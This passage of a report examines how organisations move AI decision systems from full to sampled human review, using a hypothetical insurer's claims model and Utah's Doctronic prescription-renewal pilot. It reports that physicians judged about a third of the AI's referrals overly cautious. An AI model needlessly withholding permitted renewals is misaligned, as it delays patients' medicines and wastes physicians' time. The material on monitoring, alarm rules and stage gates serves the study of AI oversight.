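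Many organisations skip this comparison. Of 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to validate the judge, and another 21 used four or fewer. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, citing a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. For example, an insurer's judge might check amounts reliably but be poor at noticing omissions.

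Many of these studies used older models. GPT-4o was the most common judge in Li and colleagues' review, and current models may do better. But if the judge and the system it grades use the same underlying model, that model may draft a wrong decision and then approve it. The insurer could then catch the error only through the experts' random sample.

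## Moving from full review to sampled review

An organisation that plans to reduce review needs stage gates, which are written rules for what evidence allows less checking and what evidence brings back full review. Zhou warns that even well-designed tests may not influence practice unless the organisation has decided which results will block a release or start an investigation. A team that has spent six months on a pilot can usually find a reason to excuse one more error than the rules allow.

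### The insurer's ladder

The insurer could start with travel claims under $1,000. Suppose it receives 6,000 of these a year, or about 115 a week, and can usually correct wrong decisions before they do much harm.

| Stage | Cases covered | Pass rule | Stop rule | Who signs the move to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Staff decide every claim; the model drafts unseen | At most two serious errors in 1,258 drafts | A third serious error | Head of audit |
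| Pre-release review | An expert checks every draft before release | Eight weeks without a software fault; reviewers catch at least 35 of 50 planted errors | A draft goes out without approval | Chief risk officer |
| Retrospective review | Decisions take effect at once; an expert checks each within a week | At most two serious errors in 1,258 decisions | A third serious error, or a backlog of more than a week | Board's risk committee |
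| Sampled review | Experts check a random 5% of decisions | No further stage; permission expires after a year | Two serious errors in four weeks of samples, or another alarm | Board's risk committee renews permission |

The silent trial measures the quality of the model's drafts, while retrospective review measures the whole process in real use, including whether the right letter reaches the right person. The stage between them tests the reviewers. Their catch rate matters because the insurer will later depend on the same people to notice problems in a small sample. If they catch only 70% of serious errors, a test that would need 1,258 outputs with perfect reviewers needs about 1,800.

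Even without that adjustment, the insurer needs 11 weeks to collect 1,258 of these claims, and it has to do so twice. The ladder therefore takes at least 30 weeks for one kind of claim.

The head of claims should be able to halt the system at any time without asking anyone, but only the person who signed for the stage should be able to restart it.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes similar stages for software that reads invoices and bank statements: measurement only, human-assisted use, automation of low-risk categories, and full automation within a defined scope. The paper is theoretical and includes no results from use. Its most practical detail is that the permission must name the documents, later actions and operating conditions it covers. The insurer's permission might cover "travel claims under $1,000, on the 2026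 policy wording, submitted through the website", so a claim on an older wording would still go to a person.

### Widening permission by category

A good result on small travel claims is weak evidence about home claims, which involve different policy terms and documents. An overall result can also hide poor results in one category, as it did with injury claims. Lonkar therefore requires the upper confidence bound for each critical kind of error to be below its own limit, regardless of the average. The insurer can apply the same rule to categories of claim.

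This takes a lot of expert time because each category needs its own sample. If the insurer divides its claims into small travel, other travel, home, motor and injury, five tests of 1,258 outputs each take about 1,570 hours, compared with 315 for one test of all claims together. Injury claims are so few that collecting 1,258 would take seven and a half months.

More tests also create more chances to pass a bad category by luck. If the error rate were exactly 0.5% in all five categories, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 23%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the insurer could allow each test only a 1% chance of a false pass. Each sample would then grow to about 1,680 outputs, and the total time to 2,100 hours. This stricter standard makes sense if the insurer wants to tell its regulator that every category meets the limit. If it switches categories on one at a time and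 watches each closely, 5% per category is defensible.

The insurer could begin by testing the categories that have many claims and little potential for harm, and leave people in charge of the small or dangerous categories. Injury claims had a 6% error rate, so taking a large new sample of them would be a waste of time until the model improves.

### Routing by the model's confidence

A category can fail as a whole even though many of its drafts are reliable. In confidence routing, the system scores each draft. Drafts that score above a cut-off take effect, and people review the rest.

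Suppose the model makes serious errors in 1% of home claims, twice the limit. Experts judge 2,000 randomly chosen drafts from the pilot, and the insurer ranks them by score:

| Drafts released without review | Number | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 40% | 800 | 1 | 0.13% |
| Most confident 60% | 1,200 | 2 | 0.17% |
| Most confident 80% | 1,600 | 8 | 0.50% |
| All | 2,000 | 20 | 1.00% |

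Releasing the top 60% looks promising, since people would review only 40% of the drafts but see 18 of the 20 errors. However, the insurer would be choosing this cut-off because it did well on these drafts, which may be partly luck. It should test the cut-off on 1,258 new drafts that score above it, again allowing at most two serious errors. Lonkar adds that nobody should relax the cut-off after seeing the errors in this second test. If no cut-off passes, people keep reviewing every draft.

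The method depends on a score that separates good drafts from bad ones, and asking a model how sure it is often doesn't produce one. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested a small model, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. When the model rated its own 10,705 answers, it used only eight different scores, and they were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, and with its score they could release 62% of answers at 95% accuracy. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

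That concentration should help reviewers stay alert. But at 95% accuracy, the error rate is still ten times what the insurer permits. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which vendors seldom provide. A version that used only the text was less accurate.

Checks from outside the model can also help. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Singaporean bank OCBC studied models that extract fields from invoices and order forms. The team aimed for at most 10% errors and could release only 0.1% to 7% of fields when it relied on the models' own confidence. It could release 49% to 72% after adding checks on whether the print was legible, whether the value was in its usual place on the page, whether it obeyed simple rules and whether a second model agreed.

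Past expert decisions can also be used to estimate confidence in an output. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that classifies patients' courses of treatment and sends physicians the cases least supported by their earlier decisions on similar patients. In a simulation, this method reached a 5% error rate with 46% less review than random checking and 28% less than routing by the model's stated confidence.

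All such routing is weakest when a model is confident but wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three small open models answer questions about company filings, then answer each question eight more times. On one set of questions, when all eight new answers agreed with the original, the original was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time. Jin and colleagues explain that repeating a question reveals only mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. If a model misreads a flood exclusion the same way every time, it will look certain, and routing will send its wrong decisions to claimants without review.

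The insurer should therefore keep drawing random samples from the high-scoring drafts, even though they seem the least useful to check. It should also set the cut-off separately for each category, because Wang found that a classifier trained on one set of financial questions was noticeably worse at spotting errors in another.

### Monitoring after rollout

Suppose the model eventually decides all 769 claims a week. Checking a random 5% means reading about 38 decisions, which takes just under ten hours. If the serious error rate then jumps to 2%, about 15 seriously wrong decisions go out each week, but the sample contains fewer than one of them on average, and none in 46% of weeks.

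A 5% sample includes about one in every 20 wrong decisions that go out, whatever the error rate. If reviewers notice 70% of the errors in the sample, they find about one in every 29 wrong decisions.

Treating each error as an alarm would cause too many interruptions. At an error rate of 0.5%, which the insurer has accepted, about one weekly sample in six would contain a serious error. The ladder's rule raises fewer alarms because it requires two errors in four weeks. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would give a false alarm in only about 1% of four-week periods. If the rate jumps to 2%, the rule has an 81% chance of raising the alarm within four weeks, or 63% if reviewers catch 70% of errors. In those four weeks, about 60 people will have received a seriously wrong decision.

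A larger sample shortens the delay. If the insurer checked 20% of decisions for the first three months, the sample would include about three of the 15 wrong decisions made each week, and checking it would take nearly 40 hours a week. The insurer would need a higher alarm limit for the larger sample, and could return to checking 5% of decisions once the system had settled.

It also needs signals that cover the other 95%:

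- **Complaints and appeals** can come from any claimant. They arrive late, though, and rarely reveal wrongful payments. The insurer should compare their rate with the rate before the rollout, separately for each category.
- **Overrides** are the changes handlers make to drafts they still review. If handlers begin to correct twice as many home claims, the model may also be getting worse on the home claims nobody reads.
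- **Automatic checks** can cover every decision. Software can compare each payment with the policy limit and the amount in the letter, and track weekly totals.

Weekly totals can reveal errors that no single decision would. The insurer would normally refuse about 77 claims a week. If all 15 errors were wrongful refusals, it would refuse about 92, which could still be chance. Over four weeks, it would refuse about 370, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 340. This check would miss the errors if wrongful refusals and wrongful payments cancelled out.

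Jin and colleagues found that simple checks on format and arithmetic added little, because the wrong values usually looked valid. Agreement with a second model was much more informative. They note that banks must still check samples of automatically approved items, and suggest using the results to keep the confidence score up to date.

### A tested way to revert

An insurer that responds to an alarm by returning claims to people needs enough handlers to do the work. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 25 minutes, 769 claims a week take 320 hours, the work of about eight full-time handlers. An insurer that has already moved those handlers to other jobs can't revert in practice, even if that is its plan. Returning to pre-release review at ten minutes a draft would take about 130 hours a week, but it is a poor remedy when the drafts have become unreliable.

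The insurer should rehearse the change, for example by switching off the model for one category for a day every three months. This would show whether claims reach the right queue, whether handlers still have access to the old screens, and how fast the backlog grows. It would also give handlers practice at deciding claims without a draft.

Reverting stops new errors but does not correct old ones. To find and reopen the affected claims, the insurer needs a log of the model version, prompt and policy wording behind each decision. If the model has misread one exclusion since March, the insurer should be able to use the log to list everyone whose claim was refused under that exclusion.

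### When the model, prompt or data change

An error rate applies only to the system it was measured on, and a vendor can change that system without notice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described routing errors that had affected up to 16% of requests to one of its models, with no change to the interface customers used. In their own small test, a database function written by a model passed every check one day and failed one check the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, although ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure.

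One proposal is for the customer to write down what the system must do, group test cases by type of risk, and block an update if any group falls below its limit. Those who proposed this admit that they chose their own limits by intuition. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial plants, recommends fixing the model version, recording it with every decision and replaying past cases at each update. Fixing the version works only while the vendor supports it. An insurer should ask for at least three months' notice before the vendor withdraws a version, because a new silent trial takes about that long.

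Prompt changes deserve the same suspicion, even when they look like improvements. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to a prompt for answering questions from documents, and the number of tests one small model passed fell from 26 of 30 to nine. Stricter format instructions improved results on a different task. An edit meant to make the insurer's letters friendlier could similarly make its decisions worse.

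#### The FDA's change control plans

The US FDA can approve changes to medical AI in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test them and what risks they bring. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

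Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance and tests the new version on data its developers have not used. It compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against a slow decline over many updates. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it records the failure and does not make the change. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

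One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns of instability in hospital patients. The manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability. By the same logic, the insurer could not use permission to decide travel claims as permission to accuse people of fraud with a new model, even if the model seemed good at detecting fraud.

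Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers could not say why manufacturers did not use the plans more. The guidance is not binding and covers only medical devices. It also suits a manufacturer that controls its own updates better than an insurer that rents a model and can't describe the next version in advance.

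#### How much to repeat

Payzun and colleagues would treat a new search tool, prompt template or safety filter as a controlled change, just like a new model. The amount of retesting can still depend on what has changed:

| Change | What happens to earlier evidence | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or an unexplained change in behaviour | It no longer shows the error rate | A silent trial in every category, then a period of pre-release review |
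| New prompt or search tool | It is doubtful wherever outputs change | A fixed set of test cases in every category, and a fresh random sample where decisions change |
| New policy wording or claim form | It still applies to other claims | A fresh sample of the affected claims |
| New reviewers | The model's error rate stands, but the catch rate may not | The test with planted errors |

A fixed test set should include past failures and rare, dangerous cases. It can quickly show that an update is bad, but passing it does not show that the error rate is below 0.5%, because the cases are not a random sample of claims.

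The insurer can save some expert time by running the new model on the 1,258 claims from its last silent trial, because experts have already judged the old drafts. If the new model reaches a different decision or amount in 60 cases, experts need to decide only those 60 again, which takes about 15 hours at 15 minutes each. They would still have to read the new letters for false statements and omissions. The insurer can't reuse these claims indefinitely, because developers will gradually adjust the system to suit them, and old claims can't reveal problems with new kinds of claim.

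While the tests run, the old version should keep making the decisions. If the vendor has already withdrawn it, the affected categories should go back to pre-release review.

### The dispute over permanent review

Some people would never let a system reach sampled review because they see a person's judgement on each case as the safeguard. A 5% sample protects the average claimant by detecting a bad system, but it doesn't help a claimant whose wrong refusal falls outside the sample. It will also probably miss an error that happens once in 20,000 decisions, however severe. Once experienced handlers have left, the insurer may be unable to rehire them.

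The law sometimes determines whether reviewers can move to sampling, as it does for US drug specifications. In the UK, an insurer that stopped meaningfully reviewing each decision could have to give claimants the extra safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions.

The opposing view is that routine sign-off gives false assurance. Reviewers who see hundreds of good drafts miss many of the bad ones, yet their signatures make the drafts look checked. Managers may then put less effort into testing the model. Lonkar argues that a human checkpoint alone is not enough evidence of safety, and that organisations should measure how often reviewers accept errors or spoil correct work. On this view, experts would do more good by spending longer on fewer, better-chosen cases.

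Whether full or sampled review catches more errors depends on what share of the errors is in the selected drafts and how much the extra time per draft raises reviewers' catch rate. The insurer can measure both. Suppose the model makes 200 serious errors in 40,000 drafts. Reviewing every draft for ten minutes takes about 6,700 hours, and reviewers who catch 70% of the errors find 140. In the same time, they could spend 25 minutes on each of 16,000 selected drafts. Suppose those drafts contained 85% of the errors, roughly the share that Alves and Vermeersch achieved by sending 38% of answers to review. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 90%, reviewers would find 153 errors.

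Selection can also work much less well. In one of Wang's tests, the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful contained only 45% of the errors. At that rate, reviewers who caught every error in the selected drafts would still find only 90 of the 200. The insurer should therefore keep checking every draft unless its reviewers catch fewer than 45% of errors in routine review.

Cost matters too. By Lonkar's rule, review is worthwhile when

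(error rate before review − error rate after review) × cost of an error > cost of the review.

If a review costs $15 and catches 70% of errors, it lowers a 0.5% error rate to 0.15%, so it is worthwhile only if a serious error costs more than about $4,300. For injury claims with an error rate of 6%, the threshold is about $360. The cost of an error has to include the harm to the claimant, which the insurer has a financial reason to underestimate. People could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree in good faith about whether review should be permanent.

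The insurer could keep permanent review only for refusals, since wrongful refusals harm claimants most. At about 77 refusals a week and 25 minutes each, this would take about 32 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Handlers should decide these claims before seeing the model's draft.

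## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah's plan for AI prescription renewals starts with review before release, then moves to retrospective review and later to review of a sample, a sequence similar to the insurer's. Under an agreement with the state, the health technology company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs.

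State law normally leaves decisions about prescription renewals to licensed practitioners. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with a licensing agency to temporarily relax a state rule for one company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. Although the title calls it a draft, officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time. Doctronic launched the service in January 2026.

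### How a renewal works

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers the system's questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, and any side effects, new medicines or new health problems.

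If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends renewal. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The most dangerous error is a renewal that a careful physician would have refused or delayed, for example because the patient's kidney function has declined. An unnecessary referral usually does less harm, although it delays the medicine and takes up a physician's time.

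### Three phases without pass marks

The agreement sets out three phases and the measures that Doctronic must report in each:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between AI and physicians; share of renewals that reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
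| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time taken |

The agreement lists these measures as "benchmarks" but sets no passing score for any of them, so an 85% agreement rate could satisfy it as easily as a 99% rate. It also doesn't specify how many dangerous renewals would stop the pilot, and it doesn't require a silent trial before launch.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical tool must ordinarily meet "a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring. Doctronic's agreement contains no such number, so the office will decide what is good enough for phase two after seeing the results.

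#### Which 250?

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the 250 threshold counts patients or prescriptions. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients. In January 2026, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. According to the FAQ, the state has changed the rule, and each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The company may have been working this way before the state updated the agreement.

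The new rule is a major improvement. The agreement lists drugs in at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and drugs that prevent blood clots. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across nine classes, each class would have about 28. Finding no errors in 28 renewals would be consistent with an error rate as high as 10%, compared with 1.2% for 250 renewals. If the state's groups match these classes, phase one now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions.

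Grouping drugs by class can still hide differences between them. The class for inflammation and pain includes both the allergy drug cetirizine and the steroid prednisone, so 250 renewals in that class could include very few for prednisone.

#### All of phase two, or a tenth of it?

In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check a 10% sample in phase two. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase, and the FAQ's list of changes to the contract doesn't include a smaller sample. So the requirement still appears to apply, and the 10% figure may come from phase three.

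The difference matters because in phase two, renewals would reach pharmacies without a physician's approval for the first time. If each patient made one request, a 10% sample would cover about 100 decisions. Finding no errors in 100 decisions is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures:

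| AI's recommendation | Share of requests | Physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% appropriate; 9% needed more information |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | 69% appropriate; 31% overly cautious |

When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

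Neither article gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and the first physician would have accepted about 164 of these. The second would have accepted about 11 of the other 16, leaving five that neither accepted. The 95% confidence interval for the first physician's agreement rate would then run from about 86% to 94%. The state should publish the counts so that readers can calculate the real interval.

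#### What the agreement figures leave out

The 97% figure favors the AI because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. A stricter measure would be the share of renewals that both physicians accepted. That share is at most 91%, and probably lower, because a second physician would have questioned some of the renewals the first one accepted.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been careful, but their employer needed good results to move to the next phase. They were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, which makes automation bias a risk. The published figures don't show how many bad renewals they would have caught. Doctronic could measure this by adding test cases with known errors to the queue.

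Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the system failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the renewal could look appropriate to both the AI and the physician. The agreement calls for reviewers to assess the accuracy of the medication history, but the reported results don't include a figure for this. An independent team could interview a random sample of patients again and compare their answers with their medical records.

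The 9% of renewals with disagreements were not necessarily dangerous, since a physician who asks for a recent blood test may still renew the drug once the result arrives. An update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page about three months after launch reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreement cases using a published risk scale. The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". They help show how severe the problems were, but cover only those that reviewers noticed.

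By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Because a physician had to approve every renewal, the lack of reports is better evidence about the AI and its reviewers together than about the AI alone. Some harms also take time to appear, a patient may not connect a later illness with a renewal, and 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare harm.

#### Comparing the AI with physicians

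*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI's recommendations as often as they agree with each other. This is the right kind of comparison, since physicians also differ over renewals. But the slides give no figures and don't explain how the state measured agreement between clinicians.

The second opinions described so far could not supply a fair baseline because they covered only disputed cases, and the second physician disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of them. A fair baseline would require two physicians to review each request in a random sample. Even if the AI agreed with physicians as often as they agreed with each other, it might still be less safe, because its mistakes could be more serious than a physician's.

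#### Too much caution

Referrals that physicians considered overly cautious made up about 9% of all requests (31% of the 28% that were referred). The state welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was not "rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests.

Tuning the system to renew more prescriptions would improve access but weaken the evidence from phase one. The extra renewals would come from cases that the present system classifies as doubtful, and physicians might dispute more than 9% of them. Doctronic should have physicians review a fresh sample of these cases before release, even if the drug group has already reached 250.

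### The earlier claim of 99% agreement

In its proposal to the state before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, and a department spokesperson told Axios that the AI's "prescription recommendations" had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

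That description goes beyond what the study tested. Urgent care mostly involves new problems, while a renewal depends on how a long-term condition has changed and whether the patient has had the right tests. Evidence that the AI gives sensible advice about a sore throat doesn't show that it would stop a blood pressure drug when it should.

The measure of agreement also seems to have been generous. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so it differed in about 95, but the treatment plans differed in only four. The study therefore counted the plans as matching in at least 91 cases where the diagnoses differed. This can be reasonable, because two viral infections may both be treated with rest and fluids. But it makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans a poor guide to how often the AI reaches the right medical conclusion.

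Experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. Some of the mismatches were therefore probably the clinician's mistakes. The study gave Utah a reason to try the system, but the pilot's 91% figure, despite its flaws, is more relevant to renewals.

### Calls to suspend the pilot

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

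The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before release. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, invited the board to review the data, and complained that the board should have agreed on its recommendation in a public meeting.

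The state's answer is reasonable for phase one, provided the physicians review carefully. It is much weaker for the later phases, when patients would receive medicines before anyone had checked the decision. The state promised that the system would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two, but did not define that term.

The American College of Physicians said in a joint letter to the board's chair that AI should complement physicians' judgement, not supplant it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued in May that renewals often require individual judgement and are not a low-risk administrative task. The state's best response is that ordinary renewals often fall short of this ideal too. The pilot could show whether the AI is worse than the care patients would otherwise get, but only if it also measures errors in ordinary renewals.

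#### Who is accountable

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considered the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injured a patient, according to TechTarget. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

In a May review of Doctronic's terms of service, the office found a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or insure themselves.

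Professional discipline is less clear. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for the physicians responsible are "untouched". But under Doctronic's agreement, the state will not enforce certain professional conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, though a patient could still sue. From phase two, this protection would also cover prescriptions that no physician had read before release.

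### Health records and riskier drugs

Critics also objected that the system could renew a drug without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not whether a recent blood test was abnormal or a specialist has advised stopping the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considered three options:

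- **Require records.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment.
- **Encourage records.** Doctronic would recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit and record the reasons of patients who declined.
- **Change nothing.** The pilot would continue on its existing terms.

The office recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement. It noted that telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without earlier records, and that most states let pharmacists provide some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. It also worried that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

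The office acknowledges in the memorandum that these comparisons have limits. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also accepts that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

Two of the memorandum's reasons for not requiring records are weak. The first is that physicians check every renewal in phase one, but that protection ends when phase two begins. The second is that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which full records matter most, but the list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. A compromise would be to encourage records in phase one and, from phase two, require either records or a video appointment for selected drugs.

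The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs:

| Drugs | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding and other warning signs before each refill; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months |
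| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

The FAQ confirms that the state has removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines. It is less clear how far Doctronic has implemented the other safeguards. The changes show that outside criticism can improve a pilot, but also that the original vetting missed risks that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later spotted.

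### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after launch. In late November, the FAQ announced no move to phase two, which it said still required the office's approval. It listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said that any continuation would need a decision. It is unclear whether the office has made one.

If the pilot did not leave phase one during its first year, it has not yet tested its unusual feature, AI renewal without a physician's prior approval. The slow progress may be due to caution, low demand or the larger number of prescriptions now required. So far, the state has learned mostly about how a physician and an AI work together.

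There is also little evidence of benefit. When the pilot began, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* to track access, safety, cost and whether patients took their medicines more reliably. After about three months, the office had only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages. It had chosen to measure safety first and scheduled most other measurements for later phases.

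Utah had started an independent review by August. Its value will depend on whether the reviewers also judge a random sample of the renewals that Doctronic's physicians accepted.

### Utah's other pilots

Utah has since approved other companies, including Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Legion's agreement, unlike Doctronic's, sets a minimum rate at which physicians must agree with the system. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review before release, and 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

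Legion therefore passes the first test with up to four disagreements in 250 requests. If physicians would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions, the system has about a 13% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second test, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, but by then many of its prescriptions would have reached patients.

Doctronic's early results would miss Legion's first pass mark, using either the 91% figure or the more generous 97%. The comparison is inexact because Doctronic covers many more kinds of drug and its physicians may have counted disagreements differently. Still, the state has accepted a numerical standard for Legion's system but not for Doctronic's broader one. Pass marks also have a drawback when a company's own physicians do the reviewing, because a 98% target gives them another reason to agree with the AI.

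#### The October 2026 expansion

In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), August AI plans to renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Neither pilot had begun by October 8.

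The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system issues first prescriptions. The system assesses adults with acne from facial photographs and answers to set questions, then chooses from approved topical treatments. The pilot does not cover severe acne or oral drugs. A physician will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is released. For the next 500 patients, a physician will review all prescriptions daily after release, and after that will check a sample each week.

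Nolla's first phase is less than half the size of Doctronic's original one, although first prescriptions require more judgement than renewals. Reviewing 100 cases can at best put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. That may be acceptable if the worst likely result is a rash or an ineffective cream, but not for a drug that prevents strokes. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. As with Doctronic's 99.2%, the state should ask who the clinicians were and what counted as agreement.

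The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Health systems like these could help with missing records because they hold their own patients' test results and notes from earlier visits.

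It is unclear whether the pilot complies with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law allows AI to prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme, which reduces the immediate risk of enforcement but does not settle the legal questions.

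#### Stricter vetting and reporting

The state has changed how it approves pilots. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and evaluators from outside the state government will vet new proposals. Mello has joined clinicians and researchers on an advisory group. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals, which is a considerable workload.

Companies will also have to publish more. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects a public report every quarter with the date of each move to a new phase and the results that justified it. The report should compare the rate of disagreement between AI and physicians with a measured rate of disagreement between physicians, and describe the disputed cases.

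These requirements would fix several problems with Doctronic's early results. But the minimum list does not include the number of cases, how the company chose them or who employed the reviewers. A company could therefore report 99% agreement without saying whether the figure was based on 100 cases or 10,000.

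## Pilots in finance, legal document review and public services

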